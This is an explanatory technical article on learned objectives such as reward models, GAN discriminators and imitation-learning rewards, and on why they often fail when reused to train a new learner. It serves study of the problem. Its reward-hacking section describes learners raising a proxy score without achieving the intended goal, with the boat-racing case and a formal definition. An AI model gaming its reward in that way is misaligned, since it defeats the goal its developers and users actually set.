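# When a learned objective only works for the learner it was trained with

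## What it means for an objective to depend on its learner

Machine-learning systems usually improve by raising a score. Programmers can write the scoring rule by hand for some tasks, but for many others nobody knows how. A second system then learns the rule, called a learned objective, from examples or people's judgements, often while the first system is already training on it. Learned objectives take time and human labour to build, so people naturally want to reuse them to train other systems. Reuse can work, but it sometimes fails badly.

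Suppose a simulated robot is learning to run. People watch pairs of short clips of its attempts and pick the better one, a network learns a reward from their choices, and the robot practises until it runs well. An engineer then freezes the reward network and uses it to train a new robot with the same body and training algorithm, so only the learner is new. The new robot may never learn to run, even though a reward that no longer shifts during training should make learning easier. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) reports failures like this in HalfCheetah, a standard simulated runner.

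### Learners and objectives

A learner is a system being trained to score well on an objective. It includes the architecture, training algorithm and starting point, since changing any of them can change what the system learns. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat whose policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise, and which earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. A language model's policy is a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt.

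The thermostat's reward is fixed, and so is the rule for winning at chess. Checkmate wins whether a beginner, a grandmaster or a newly trained chess program delivers it. A fixed objective can still be a bad one, but replacing the learner does not change it.

Learned objectives come in several forms. A reward model is a network that scores behaviour, and a policy trains to raise that score. A discriminator is a network that separates target examples, such as real photographs, from a learner's imitations, and its output trains the learner to imitate better. A critic estimates how well a given policy will do from a given point onwards, for instance a player's chance of winning from the present position. A distilled critic is a critic or grader trained to reproduce a larger model's assessments, or the success rates measured by running one particular model many times. A judge is a language model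 that grades or compares other models' responses, usually under written instructions. It differs somewhat from the others because it need not have trained alongside any of the models it grades.

Reward models are the clearest example of an objective and a learner coming to depend on each other. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on goals that are hard to program, such as getting a robot to scramble an egg. A person cannot score everything an agent does over hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, so they trained a network to predict the person's choices and let the agent practise with those predictions as its reward.

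Their method runs three processes at once. As the agent acts, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the predicted reward. A person picks the better clip from pairs showing a second or two of the agent's behaviour. Supervised learning refits the network that predicts the reward to all the comparisons collected so far. Each change in the policy affects which clips the person compares next, and refitting the network to those comparisons changes the reward that the policy trains on.

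The fresh clips in this loop are on-policy data, meaning examples that the policy now in training has produced. Data from any other source are off-policy. People who tune language models use "on-policy" more loosely, as Lambert notes, and include responses from an earlier saved version of the same model. The distinction matters because the policy changes during training. Comparisons from the first hour show a beginner's behaviour, so a reward fitted only to those is based on little evidence about competent behaviour. Reusing a reward to train a new agent raises the opposite concern, since a reward fitted mostly to competent behaviour may be a poor guide for a beginner.

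### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two things is better than to give either of them a consistent mark. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If a reward model gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

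If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, which the formula converts to a 73% chance that A wins the comparison. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. If the person chose A, the penalty is about 0.31. If the person chose B, it is about 1.31, and the network's weights shift to narrow or reverse the gap. For clips of behaviour, each clip's score is the sum of the rewards at its steps. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

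The predicted preference depends only on the gap between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as any other pair one point apart, so a raw score has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats a reward model as a proxy and recommends checking its accuracy on unseen comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to.

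The penalty covers only pairs that somebody compared, which matters when the objective is reused with a different learner. If the network gives a score of 5 to a response C that is unlike anything in the data, then by the formula C should beat A 95% of the time, though no person has ever seen C and it may be gibberish. As long as the learner produces only responses like A and B, this error has no effect and nobody notices it. A different learner that produces C will learn to produce it more often. McKinney and colleagues call such spurious high scores "reward delusions".

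### Three kinds of dependence

An objective can depend on its learner in at least three ways, each of which requires a different fix.

The learner's own behaviour may be part of the formula for the objective. This is dependence by definition. A golf handicap works like this: it comes from one player's past scores, and it is simply the wrong number for anybody else. The clearest technical example is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator produces samples, such as images, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample is real. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, likens the pair to a counterfeiter and the police. If half of the samples are real, the best possible discriminator gives a sample $x$ the score

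$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{model}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the density of real samples at $x$ and $p_{\text{model}}$ is the density of the generator's samples there. An image four times as common in the real data as in the generator's output scores 0.8. Now bring in another generator that produces the same image four times too often. The correct score becomes 0.2. Neither number is a mistake; they answer questions about two different generators. Critics have the same property, since a chess position that is nearly won for a grandmaster may be lost for a novice.

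With dependence by data, the right answer may be the same for every learner, but the network has learned it only for the kinds of behaviour in its training data, most of which came from the original learner. Its outputs for other kinds of behaviour are guesses. Response C is an example.

Dependence by learning signal is the least intuitive of the three, because the objective may rank every outcome correctly and still teach a particular learner very little. A piano examiner who ranks concert pianists perfectly but gives every beginner a zero is of no use to beginners. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem for language models in terms of reward variance, which is how widely a reward model's scores spread over the outputs that a given policy is likely to produce. Suppose half of one language model's likely responses to a prompt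 score 0.50 and half score 0.52, while another's are split evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. The variance is 0.0001 for the first model and 0.16 for the second, so the same reward model gives the first very little to learn from, even though it ranks both models' responses correctly.

One way to tell the three apart is to imagine unlimited, perfect data on every possible behaviour. Dependence by data would disappear, but the other two would remain. A discriminator's target would still contain the old generator's density, and the examiner would still give all beginners a zero.

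A GAN's discriminator can show all three kinds of dependence. Its formula includes its generator, and all its examples of fakes come from that generator. It can also fail to give the generator a useful training signal. Goodfellow explains that in the simplest version of the game, when a discriminator rejects a generator's samples with high confidence, that generator's gradient vanishes, leaving almost no indication of which way to change.

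### Reward hacking

Researchers call it reward hacking when a learner raises its learned score without improving what the score was meant to measure, or while making it worse. This also happens with hand-written objectives. In one well-known case, a boat in a racing game circled endlessly to collect bonus items instead of racing.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy reward and a true reward as hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic. The proxy therefore ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (1 against 0), although the owner prefers the second plan (2 against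 1). A proxy that counted the attic and the bedroom would be safe because it would never strictly prefer a plan that the owner likes less.

Hackability is defined relative to a set of policies, so it depends on what the learner can do. In a variation of the example, the robot's battery lasts for only one room and it must follow a fixed plan. It can clean nothing or any single room, and among those options the attic-only proxy never prefers a worse plan to a better one. With a bigger battery, the same proxy becomes hackable because the robot can do more, even though the reward hasn't changed. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set includes every policy that can randomize its actions, any pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one rates them all equally.

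That standard is strict, perhaps too strict for practical purposes. Hackability means that a bad swap exists somewhere among the available policies. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, this does not determine whether the policy that training produces will be beneficial or harmful.

### The retraining test

One can test whether a learned objective works without its original learner by freezing the objective at the end of a run, training a fresh learner on it from scratch, and measuring the result by the true goal. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) did this in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, using video games, where the game's score can stand in for the true goal. McKinney and colleagues based their whole study on this procedure. They call the original agent the sampler, since it supplies the behaviour to compare, and the fresh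 one the relearner.

The sampler's success doesn't show that the frozen reward would work for another learner, partly because the reward was repaired during training. When an agent in joint training finds a loophole, its bad behaviour soon turns up in the clips, a person marks it down, and the next refit lowers the reward for it. The sampler's final policy is therefore the product of a series of reward functions and corrections, and the frozen reward is only the last of the series. Once the reward is frozen, there is also no longer a person correcting it when an agent finds a loophole.

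By the end of training, the sampler does the task well, and the reward only has to maintain that performance. A relearner starts from random behaviour and has to get past behaviours that the sampler stopped producing long ago or never produced. The early comparisons stay in the data and give the relearner some guidance, but there may be too few of them, or they may cover the wrong mistakes.

A retraining test can fail for different reasons. Ibarz and colleagues distinguish a reward model's failure to fit its data from an agent's failure to maximise the learned reward, and comparing the learned score with the true score helps to tell which has happened. If the learned score climbs while the true score stays low, the relearner is hacking the reward. If both stay low, the relearner never managed to raise the learned score, which suggests a problem with the learning signal or a bad training run.

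A learned reward can pass the test and still fail in a different environment. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a learned reward that responded to a goal block disappearing from the screen, while the true reward was for reaching the block. Agents trained on either reward did about equally well. But in a world containing an object that destroyed the block, the learned reward would lead an agent to that object, for a true return of zero.

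Researchers disagree about how far learned rewards can be reused. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which covers methods for inferring a reward from observed behaviour, describes rewards as more portable than policies, because a small change in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, can make a policy useless while the goal stays the same. Goals do seem more portable, but a network fitted to one learner's behaviour may not have captured the goal. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the failure to train new agents from scratch among the reasons to doubt that it has. Skalse and colleagues suggest that learned rewards are perhaps best seen as aids to training a policy, not as specifications to optimise, though they add that their conservative definitions weaken this conclusion.

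For McKinney and colleagues, whether this dependence is a problem depends on what the reward is for. Someone who needs only one passable policy, in exactly the environment it was trained in, can keep the policy and discard the reward, but someone who hopes to train a stronger algorithm or a different architecture later needs the reward itself to be right.

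## Reusing the discriminator of a generative adversarial network

A discriminator's correct scores depend on its generator, so a frozen discriminator is usually wrong for a new generator and soon becomes wrong for the old one too. People reuse discriminators successfully, but mostly for tasks other than training a generator from scratch.

### The generator inside the formula

A generator turns random numbers into samples. At each training step, the discriminator scores a batch of real examples and a batch of generated ones. Training then adjusts the discriminator's weights to make its scores more accurate, and the generator's weights to raise the scores of its samples. As Goodfellow points out, the generator's loss does not refer to the training data. Everything the generator learns about real examples therefore comes through the discriminator.

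The discriminator is an ordinary classifier, with the same logarithmic penalty as a reward model, applied here to the labels "real" and "fake". With equal numbers of real and generated examples, a particular sample $x$ contributes to the average penalty in proportion to

$$-p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) - p_{\text{model}}(x)\log\bigl(1 - D(x)\bigr)$$

The first term covers the occasions when $x$ comes from the data, and the second those when it comes from the generator. Suppose that the discriminator can set $D(x)$ separately for every $x$, and that both densities are above zero. The penalty is lowest where its slope with respect to $D(x)$ is zero, and solving for $D(x)$ there gives the formula from the previous section:

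$$\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{D(x)} = \frac{p_{\text{model}}(x)}{1 - D(x)} \quad\text{and so}\quad D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{model}}(x)}$$

Suppose there are only two possible images, A and B. Real images are A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, while the generator produces A 20% of the time and B 80%. The best discriminator gives A a score of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8 and B a score of 0.2.

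If we now freeze that discriminator and train the generator on it until it converges, the generator ends up producing only A. When it produces A with probability $q$, its average score is $0.8q + 0.2(1 - q) = 0.2 + 0.6q$, which rises until $q = 1$. Generators usually train on the logarithm of the score, but the result is the same because A then scores −0.22 and B −1.61. On its way to 100% A, the generator passes through the correct mix of 80% A and 20% B, but it doesn't stop there because its average score is still rising.

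In ordinary training the scores would have changed along the way:

| Generator's mix of A and B | Best score for A | Best score for B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.44 | 1.00 |

Once the generator matches the data, both images score 0.5 and the generator gains nothing by favouring either. If it overshoots and produces only A, an updated discriminator scores B higher, which pushes the generator back towards B. No row of the table has the correct mix as its unique best response. Goodfellow likewise argues that, for GANs in general, a generator facing a fixed discriminator does best by turning every input into the one sample that the discriminator rates most real. He offers this as a possible cause of mode collapse, a common failure in which a generator produces only a few of the kinds of sample found in the data.

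The frozen discriminator initially moved the generator in the right direction, and a generator that produces only A is arguably closer to the data than the original was. Training briefly against a frozen discriminator can therefore help, but it is hard to know when to stop.

A GAN that trains perfectly ends with a discriminator that outputs 0.5 for every input, so a new generator could learn nothing from it. *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) reports something close to this in a toy experiment where a GAN learned a simple bell-shaped distribution. The generator had learned the distribution well by about iteration 8,000, and discriminators saved after that point no longer gave useful judgements, even of earlier and worse generators.

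### Forgetting earlier failures

In principle, a discriminator could output 0.5 for good samples and still reject bad ones. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because the generated samples in each update come only from the current generator. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, treat each version of the generator as a new classification task and show that learning the latest task can make the discriminator forget what it learned from earlier ones.

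Their clearest demonstration uses real data that form eight clusters around a circle. The discriminator at iteration 3,500 classified samples that the generator had produced at iteration 3,000 as real. The discriminators' scores rose with distance from the generator's current samples, even in directions with no real data, so a generator trained against one of these discriminators, frozen, would move into regions with no real data. When both networks kept training, the generated samples moved around the circle indefinitely. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) gives the same explanation for why collapsed generators return to kinds of sample they had abandoned, which is that the discriminator no longer rejects those samples.

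On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Thanh-Tung and Tran tracked the discriminator's scores for a fixed set of fake images between iterations 10,000 and 200,000. In a plain GAN, the score for the same image fluctuated seemingly at random. Adding a gradient penalty, which discourages the discriminator's output from changing steeply between real and fake examples, kept the scores steady and below 0.5. The plain GAN was a small network with a basic training algorithm, which probably exaggerates the problem. A convolutional network, the standard type for images, forgot less when trained on faces but had trouble again on the more varied CIFAR-10 photographs.

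An even simpler experiment in the same paper shows how training on an old fake can make a frozen discriminator usable. The real data are a single number, zero, and the generator also outputs a single number. A discriminator trained only on the current fake learns scores that fall towards the fake and rise without limit on the other side of zero. With this discriminator frozen, the generator would move past zero and keep going. Adding one old fake from the other side of zero to the training data made the discriminator's scores peak at zero, so a generator trained against that frozen version would settle there.

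So better coverage can fix dependence by data. It is enough here because the target is a single point, and a generator that maximizes the score should end up at a single point. It would not be enough for the generator of As and Bs, which has to produce a mixture. Storing old fakes also becomes impractical for images, since the number needed to represent a distribution grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

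### Why training both networks at once may matter

Retraining the discriminator to perfection for every new generator would, in theory, avoid both problems. The generator would then minimise the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions that doesn't change during training. Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar (2019), in *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs*, argue that minimising this divergence cannot be why GANs work. With a finite set of real images, a perfect discriminator can give high scores to exactly those images and low scores to everything else, so the divergence is at its maximum for every generator, good or bad. Limiting how sharply scores can differ between similar images avoids this, but it requires a definition of "similar", and the usual pixel-by-pixel distance matches human perception poorly.

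Their alternative explanation is implicit competitive regularization, meaning that training two networks simultaneously creates stable points that do not exist when one network trains and the other stays fixed. They illustrate it with a game in which one player chooses $x$ to minimise $x^2 + 10xy + y^2$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it. With $x$ fixed, the second player can raise the value without limit by moving $y$ further from 0. If both players move at once, with step sizes of 0.09 for $x$ and 0.01 for $y$, they settle at (0, 0), even though $y = 0$ is the second player's worst choice when $x = 0$. With step sizes of 0.03 for both, they diverge, so the stability depends on how fast each player learns.

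Schäfer and colleagues then looked for the effect in a real GAN. They trained one on MNIST until it produced good digits, then froze the generator and kept training the discriminator. Its loss fell rapidly to almost zero, whereas in joint training it had stayed roughly stable. This over-trained discriminator was a nearly perfect classifier, but a few steps of generator training against a frozen copy were enough to fool it. The discriminator from joint training was less accurate but much harder to fool when frozen.

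In another test they trained new discriminators against fixed generators of varying quality. Every discriminator eventually reached near-perfect accuracy, but took longer against the better generators. Image quality therefore affected how fast a discriminator learned but not its final accuracy, and a frozen discriminator no longer learns. Their broader theory rests on the hypothesis that networks pick up visually obvious flaws first, which they support but do not establish. Goodfellow takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks GANs work by estimating the ratio of the data density to the generator's density, so the discriminator should be as close to optimal as possible, and he would fix weak gradients by changing the generator's loss function. His account doesn't favour a frozen discriminator either, because the ratio is specific to one generator.

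A discriminator may detect what a generator is missing without providing a gradient that helps the generator learn it. In *On-line Adaptative Curriculum Learning for GANs*, Doan, Monteiro and colleagues (2018) took a generator that had learned only two of eight clusters and continued its training on all eight. With a single large discriminator, it learned two more. With three discriminators of different sizes, it learned all eight. The large discriminator responded to the missing clusters, but its gradients vanished around the generator's samples, so the generator could not move toward those clusters. The smaller discriminators' outputs were less detailed and changed more gradually. The discriminators were still training, so this was not a retraining test, but it is a clear case of dependence by learning signal.

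### Filtering and ranking samples

The discriminator from the two-image example can produce the correct mix when used as a filter. Rearranging the formula gives the ratio of real to generated density as $D/(1 - D)$, which is 4 for A and 0.25 for B. Rejection sampling keeps each sample with a probability equal to its ratio divided by the largest ratio, so it keeps every A and, on average, one B in sixteen. Out of 1,000 samples from the original generator, 200 are A and 800 are B. The filter keeps all 200 As and about 50 Bs, so the resulting mix is about 80% A and 20% B.

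This works because the samples still come from the generator in the formula, and because no model is being trained to raise the score. With a generator that produces A and B equally often, the same filter leaves samples that are 94% A, when the correct share is 80%. With a generator that already matches the data, it raises the share of A from 80% to 98%.

Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018) made the idea practical in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*. For their main experiment, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, they added a new output layer to the GAN's discriminator and trained it on 10,000 real images and 10,000 from the finished generator. They also had to relax the acceptance rule, because the exact version would have rejected almost every sample. Filtering raised the Inception Score, which rewards recognisable and varied images, from 62.4 to 76.1. The Fréchet Inception Distance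 between real and generated images improved by only about one point from 14.8. In a toy problem with 25 clusters, the share of high-quality samples rose from 70% to 90% without any loss of variety.

*Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (2018) acknowledges that its assumptions fail in practice. A truly optimal discriminator would have memorised the finite training set, and the paper suggests that an imperfect one may work better for that reason. *Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) criticises the reliance on a near-optimal discriminator, both in this method and in the related Metropolis-Hastings GAN, which calibrates its discriminator before using it. Filtering also cannot yield samples beyond what the generator already produces, as *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) notes.

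Discriminators can sometimes judge new generators too. Olsson and colleagues held tournaments in which saved discriminators from several GANs rated images of house numbers from many generators, including some they had never trained against. One generator built its images pixel by pixel and was not part of a GAN. The resulting rankings broadly agreed with Fréchet distance and with the researchers' own impressions, which is evidence that some of what a discriminator learns applies to generators other than the one it trained with.

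Their tests on distorted photographs give a reason not to train on those judgements. Images largely or even completely covered by black rectangles rated only slightly below images that were merely lightened. A discriminator learns which of two familiar groups a sample resembles more, so nothing in its training ensures that it will rate an unfamiliar sample as fake. A generator training on these scores could find and exploit such errors, whereas ranking finished generators involves no such search. The tournaments also pooled dozens of discriminators, which reduces the effect of any one discriminator's mistakes.

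### Correcting a medical-imaging model

Valvano, Leo and Tsaftaris (2021), in *Stop Throwing Away Discriminators! Re-using Adversaries for Test-Time Training*, went further and trained a segmentor on a frozen discriminator. The segmentor is a network that outlines parts of the heart in MRI scans. During training, a discriminator compares these outlines, called masks, with masks drawn by experts. Engineers normally discard the discriminator after training, but Valvano and colleagues keep it to correct the segmentor's mistakes on new scans.

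The authors expected forgetting to be the main obstacle. By the end of training, the segmentor's masks look realistic, so the discriminator may start giving every mask the same score, or memorise the real masks and reject all others. To prevent this, they kept showing the discriminator "fake anchors" until training ended. These are real masks corrupted by swapping patches and adding noise, and they are always labelled "fake". They also constrained the discriminator to give similar masks similar scores.

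For each new scan, the method freezes the discriminator and the segmentor and adjusts only a small block of layers in front of the segmentor for 50 steps. On one heart dataset, a standard GAN had an average Dice score, which measures overlap with the expert's mask, of 70.0. The smoothness constraints brought it to 70.9, the fake anchors to 71.2 and the correction on each scan to 72.4. These gains are modest, but the worst segmentations improved considerably.

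This set-up is easier than a retraining test for several reasons. The segmentor was trained with this discriminator and starts out nearly right, and most of its weights are frozen. Each scan also has roughly one correct mask, so maximizing the score does less harm than it does to a generator that must produce varied outputs. Even so, Valvano and colleagues found that more than about 100 steps made the results worse. The scan is not an input to the discriminator, so a realistic mask of a different heart can also score well.

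### Discriminators in current image and video generators

Most leading image and video generators are now diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture over many small steps. Adversarial training is now used largely to make them faster. *One-Forcing* (2026) describes its recent use in video as a finishing stage that cuts generation to one or a few steps. The discriminators in these systems rarely start from random weights, and the weights they inherit usually come from a diffusion model rather than an earlier GAN's discriminator.

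Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, start the generator and discriminator from the same pretrained diffusion model of 8 billion parameters. They add new output layers to the discriminator and train all of its weights against real data. Before adversarial training, they also train the generator to work in one step. Starting the discriminator from the generator's adapted weights gave worse results than starting it from the original model. Without a penalty to keep the discriminator's scores smooth near real examples, the discriminator's loss soon approached zero and the generator produced solid colour.

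The team trained on still images first and then on video. They started the video stage with the trained image generator but reset the discriminator to the original diffusion weights. This fits the formula, since the image discriminator had learned to detect the faults of a generator that was about to change. The reset doesn't prove that keeping the discriminator would have failed, and the move to video also changed the real data. *SeedVR2* (2025), which restores damaged or low-resolution video, also starts its discriminator from a pretrained diffusion network.

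Other systems freeze the pretrained network and train only small "heads" that use its internal features to classify samples as real or fake. *ROAD* (2026) describes this arrangement in LADD, a method whose "real" examples are samples from a slower diffusion model. This changes $p_{\text{data}}$, the other term in the formula. According to *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026), a video method called OSV switches its "real" examples during training, from real videos to ones made by its teacher model. A discriminator fitted to one set of videos would be out of date for the other, even with the same generator.

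The frozen part is reusable because it supplies general visual features, learned without reference to the new generator's faults. The part that classifies images as real or fake has to adapt as the generator changes. *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) found that a head copied from one of the teacher's pretrained blocks became unstable, and that small heads trained from scratch worked better. *NitroFusion* (2024) draws a different subset of heads from a large pool at each training step, updates them against the current generator and returns them. Some methods also reset the discriminator partway through training, discarding what it has learned. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) lists such resets among the measures that an earlier family of one-step and few-step generators relied on.

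## Reusing rewards learned by imitating an expert

A discriminator can learn to distinguish an expert's demonstrations from a learner's attempts, just as it can learn to distinguish real images from fake ones. Its score then becomes the learner's reward. This is a popular way to train simulated characters and robots, because demonstrating a task is often easier than writing a reward for it. The final reward is usually no use for training a second learner, and researchers have put considerable work into making it reusable.

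### Generative adversarial imitation learning

The simplest way to imitate an expert is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. Small errors compound, since each one can lead the learner into situations the expert never encountered. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations and then trains a policy on it. Many older versions had to solve a full reinforcement-learning problem every time they adjusted the reward. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) avoided this by training the policy as the generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN).

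GAIL compares how often the expert and the learner visit each state and take each action there. A state describes the situation, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. In each round, the learner acts for a while, the discriminator trains to separate the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, and a small update shifts the policy towards pairs that look like the expert's. As with images, a pair's correct score depends on how often both the expert and the learner produce it.

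This method imitated experts well. On simulated robots, the learner almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, and on a 3D humanoid it matched the expert with every amount of data tried. But, as in any GAN, perfect training leaves a discriminator that outputs 0.5 everywhere, which gives a new learner nothing to learn from. In practice the outputs still differ somewhat, but the differences reflect the last few mistakes of one particular learner. Ho and Ermon describe the discriminator as a "local cost function", which seems right because it indicates how the current policy should change next.

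### Taking the learner out of the reward

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that something useful would remain. In their method, AIRL, the discriminator has the form

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the current policy gives to action $a$ in state $s$. The program reads that probability directly from the policy, so the network only has to learn $f$. When the policy matches the expert, $D$ is still 0.5 everywhere, but this now requires $e^{f}$ to equal the expert's own action probabilities. The discriminator's output has gone flat, while $f$ still contains the expert's preferences.

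The policy trains on $\log D - \log(1 - D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The second term is an entropy bonus, which favours varied behaviour. This bonus solves the problem of the two-image generator, which produced only A when trained against a frozen discriminator, although the correct mix was 80% A and 20% B. Here $f$ would settle at $\log 0.8 = -0.22$ for A and $\log 0.2 = -1.61$ for B. Producing only A earns an average of −0.22, since completely predictable behaviour gets no bonus. The correct mix earns 0, the highest possible average. A frozen $f$ can therefore lead a fresh learner to the correct mix if the learner trains with the same bonus.

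This makes the reward independent of the old learner, but the reward still depends on the old environment. At convergence, $f$ measures how good each action was for the expert under the dynamics the expert faced, meaning the rules that determine which state follows from an action. If those rules change, copying the expert's actions may be a mistake.

### How shaping misleads an agent when the dynamics change

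Demonstrations never identify a single reward. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Each step subtracts what the previous step added for reaching the current state, so the additions cancel over a whole episode except for a constant. Researchers call this reward shaping, and it can speed up learning by giving early credit for progress.

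Suppose a robot starts at a junction. Turning left takes it to a charger, where it earns 1, and turning right takes it to a dead end, where it earns 0. Either way, the episode then ends. To keep the numbers simple, suppose also that there is no entropy bonus and that $\gamma$ is 1. Let $\Phi$ be the most the robot can still earn from each place, which is 1 at the junction and the charger, and 0 at the dead end. The shaped reward for turning left is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and for turning right it is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. At the charger it is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and at the dead end it is also 0. A network that learns this reward as a function of state and action has learned only that turning right at the junction earns −1.

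Now swap the charger and the dead end:

| Layout and reward | Total for left | Total for right | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, true reward | 1 | 0 | Left |
| Original, shaped reward | 0 | −1 | Left |
| Swapped, true reward | 0 | 1 | Right |
| Swapped, shaped reward learned earlier | 0 | −1 | Left |

The shaped reward was harmless in the original layout, but in the new layout it sends the robot to the dead end because it still scores each turn by where that turn used to lead.

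AIRL's remedy is to split $f$ into two networks:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The reward network $g$ receives only the state, so it cannot penalise turning right. The shaping network $h$ captures any part of the learned reward that has the form of shaping. In the example, $g$ would be 1 at the charger and 0 elsewhere, while $h$ would hold the three values of $\Phi$. After training, the engineer discards $h$ and the old policy, freezes $g$ and trains a new policy on it. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ matches the true reward up to a constant if the dynamics are deterministic, the states are sufficiently connected and the true reward depends only on the state. The last condition excludes some ordinary goals, such as saving energy, because their reward depends on the action.

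The first tests of the split used small random worlds with 16 states and four actions, where the state-only reward recovered the true reward. When the dynamics changed, a policy trained on the state-only reward was optimal, while one trained on a reward that also took the action as input did little better than acting at random. In the next test, a maze wall was moved to block the demonstrated route, and only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led the new agent to the goal.

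In the hardest test, a four-legged simulated "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With a new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3 on average. An earlier adversarial method scored about −44, and a policy carried over directly from GAIL scored −58.8. The comparison with GAIL shows that a reward can transfer better than a policy, but no agent was retrained on GAIL's discriminator in this test. Training on the true reward scored 315.5, so the learned reward achieved about 41% of that score. Restricting the reward to states also lowered the score on HalfCheetah, where the environment stayed the same. AIRL scored 891.9 there with a state-only reward and 1,839.8 with an unrestricted one.

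### Rewards that stay fixed once the learner succeeds

*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) keeps the reward and the discriminator in separate networks. In each round, the learner trains on the current reward. The discriminator then estimates how much more often the expert visits each state than the learner does, and the reward rises along paths through the states that the learner visits too rarely. This comparison determines how the reward changes but is not part of the reward. When the learner visits each state as often as the expert does, the reward stops changing, whereas GAIL's would become the same everywhere.

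Ni and colleagues then trained fresh agents on the frozen reward, which had been learned from one expert demonstration per task. The agents earned 93% of the expert's return on Hopper (a one-legged robot), 88% on Walker2d, 102% on HalfCheetah and 82% on the ant. An older approach, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, did about as well, at 79% to 96%. On the disabled ant, f-IRL scored 141.1 and the older approach 145.5, slightly above AIRL's 130.3. So the benefit seems to come more from having a stationary reward than from the details of f-IRL.

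In these experiments, AIRL failed to imitate the expert on most tasks even after heavy tuning, and an agent retrained on its HalfCheetah reward earned about −3% of the expert's return. Ni and colleagues had rebuilt AIRL around a different reinforcement-learning algorithm and gave it at most 16 demonstrations, while Fu and colleagues had used 50 in their imitation benchmarks. Either difference could explain AIRL's worse results. If the algorithm is responsible, then AIRL's reward does depend on its learner, because AIRL needs a suitable learner to produce a good reward.

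A stationary reward can still be uninformative in places the demonstrations never reached. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a task in which a point must travel to the centre of a square. Given four demonstrations, maximum entropy methods learned rewards that were high along the demonstrated paths and nearly flat elsewhere. Such a reward gives little guidance to an agent that starts in a new corner. This is dependence by data, although here the missing data are expert demonstrations.

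BC-IRL evaluates a reward by the policy it produces. It updates the policy using the current reward, measures how far the updated policy's actions are from the expert's, and works backwards through the update to correct the reward. Because the policy explores while it learns, the reward has to be useful away from the demonstrations too. On two robotic control tasks, the learned rewards gave more than twice the success rate of earlier methods in the hardest tests with new starting points and goals. The correction depends on the update rule of a particular algorithm (PPO in the paper), so the learned reward could in principle suit PPO better than other learners.

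### Motion priors for simulated characters

Animators want characters that complete a task and also move naturally. *AMP* (2021) gives the character one reward for the task and another for style. The style reward comes from a discriminator, called an adversarial motion prior, that is trained to tell recorded human motion from the character's own. The prior does not take the task's goal as an input, so *AMP* argues that a single prior can serve many tasks. However, the character motion used to train it still comes from one character learning one task.

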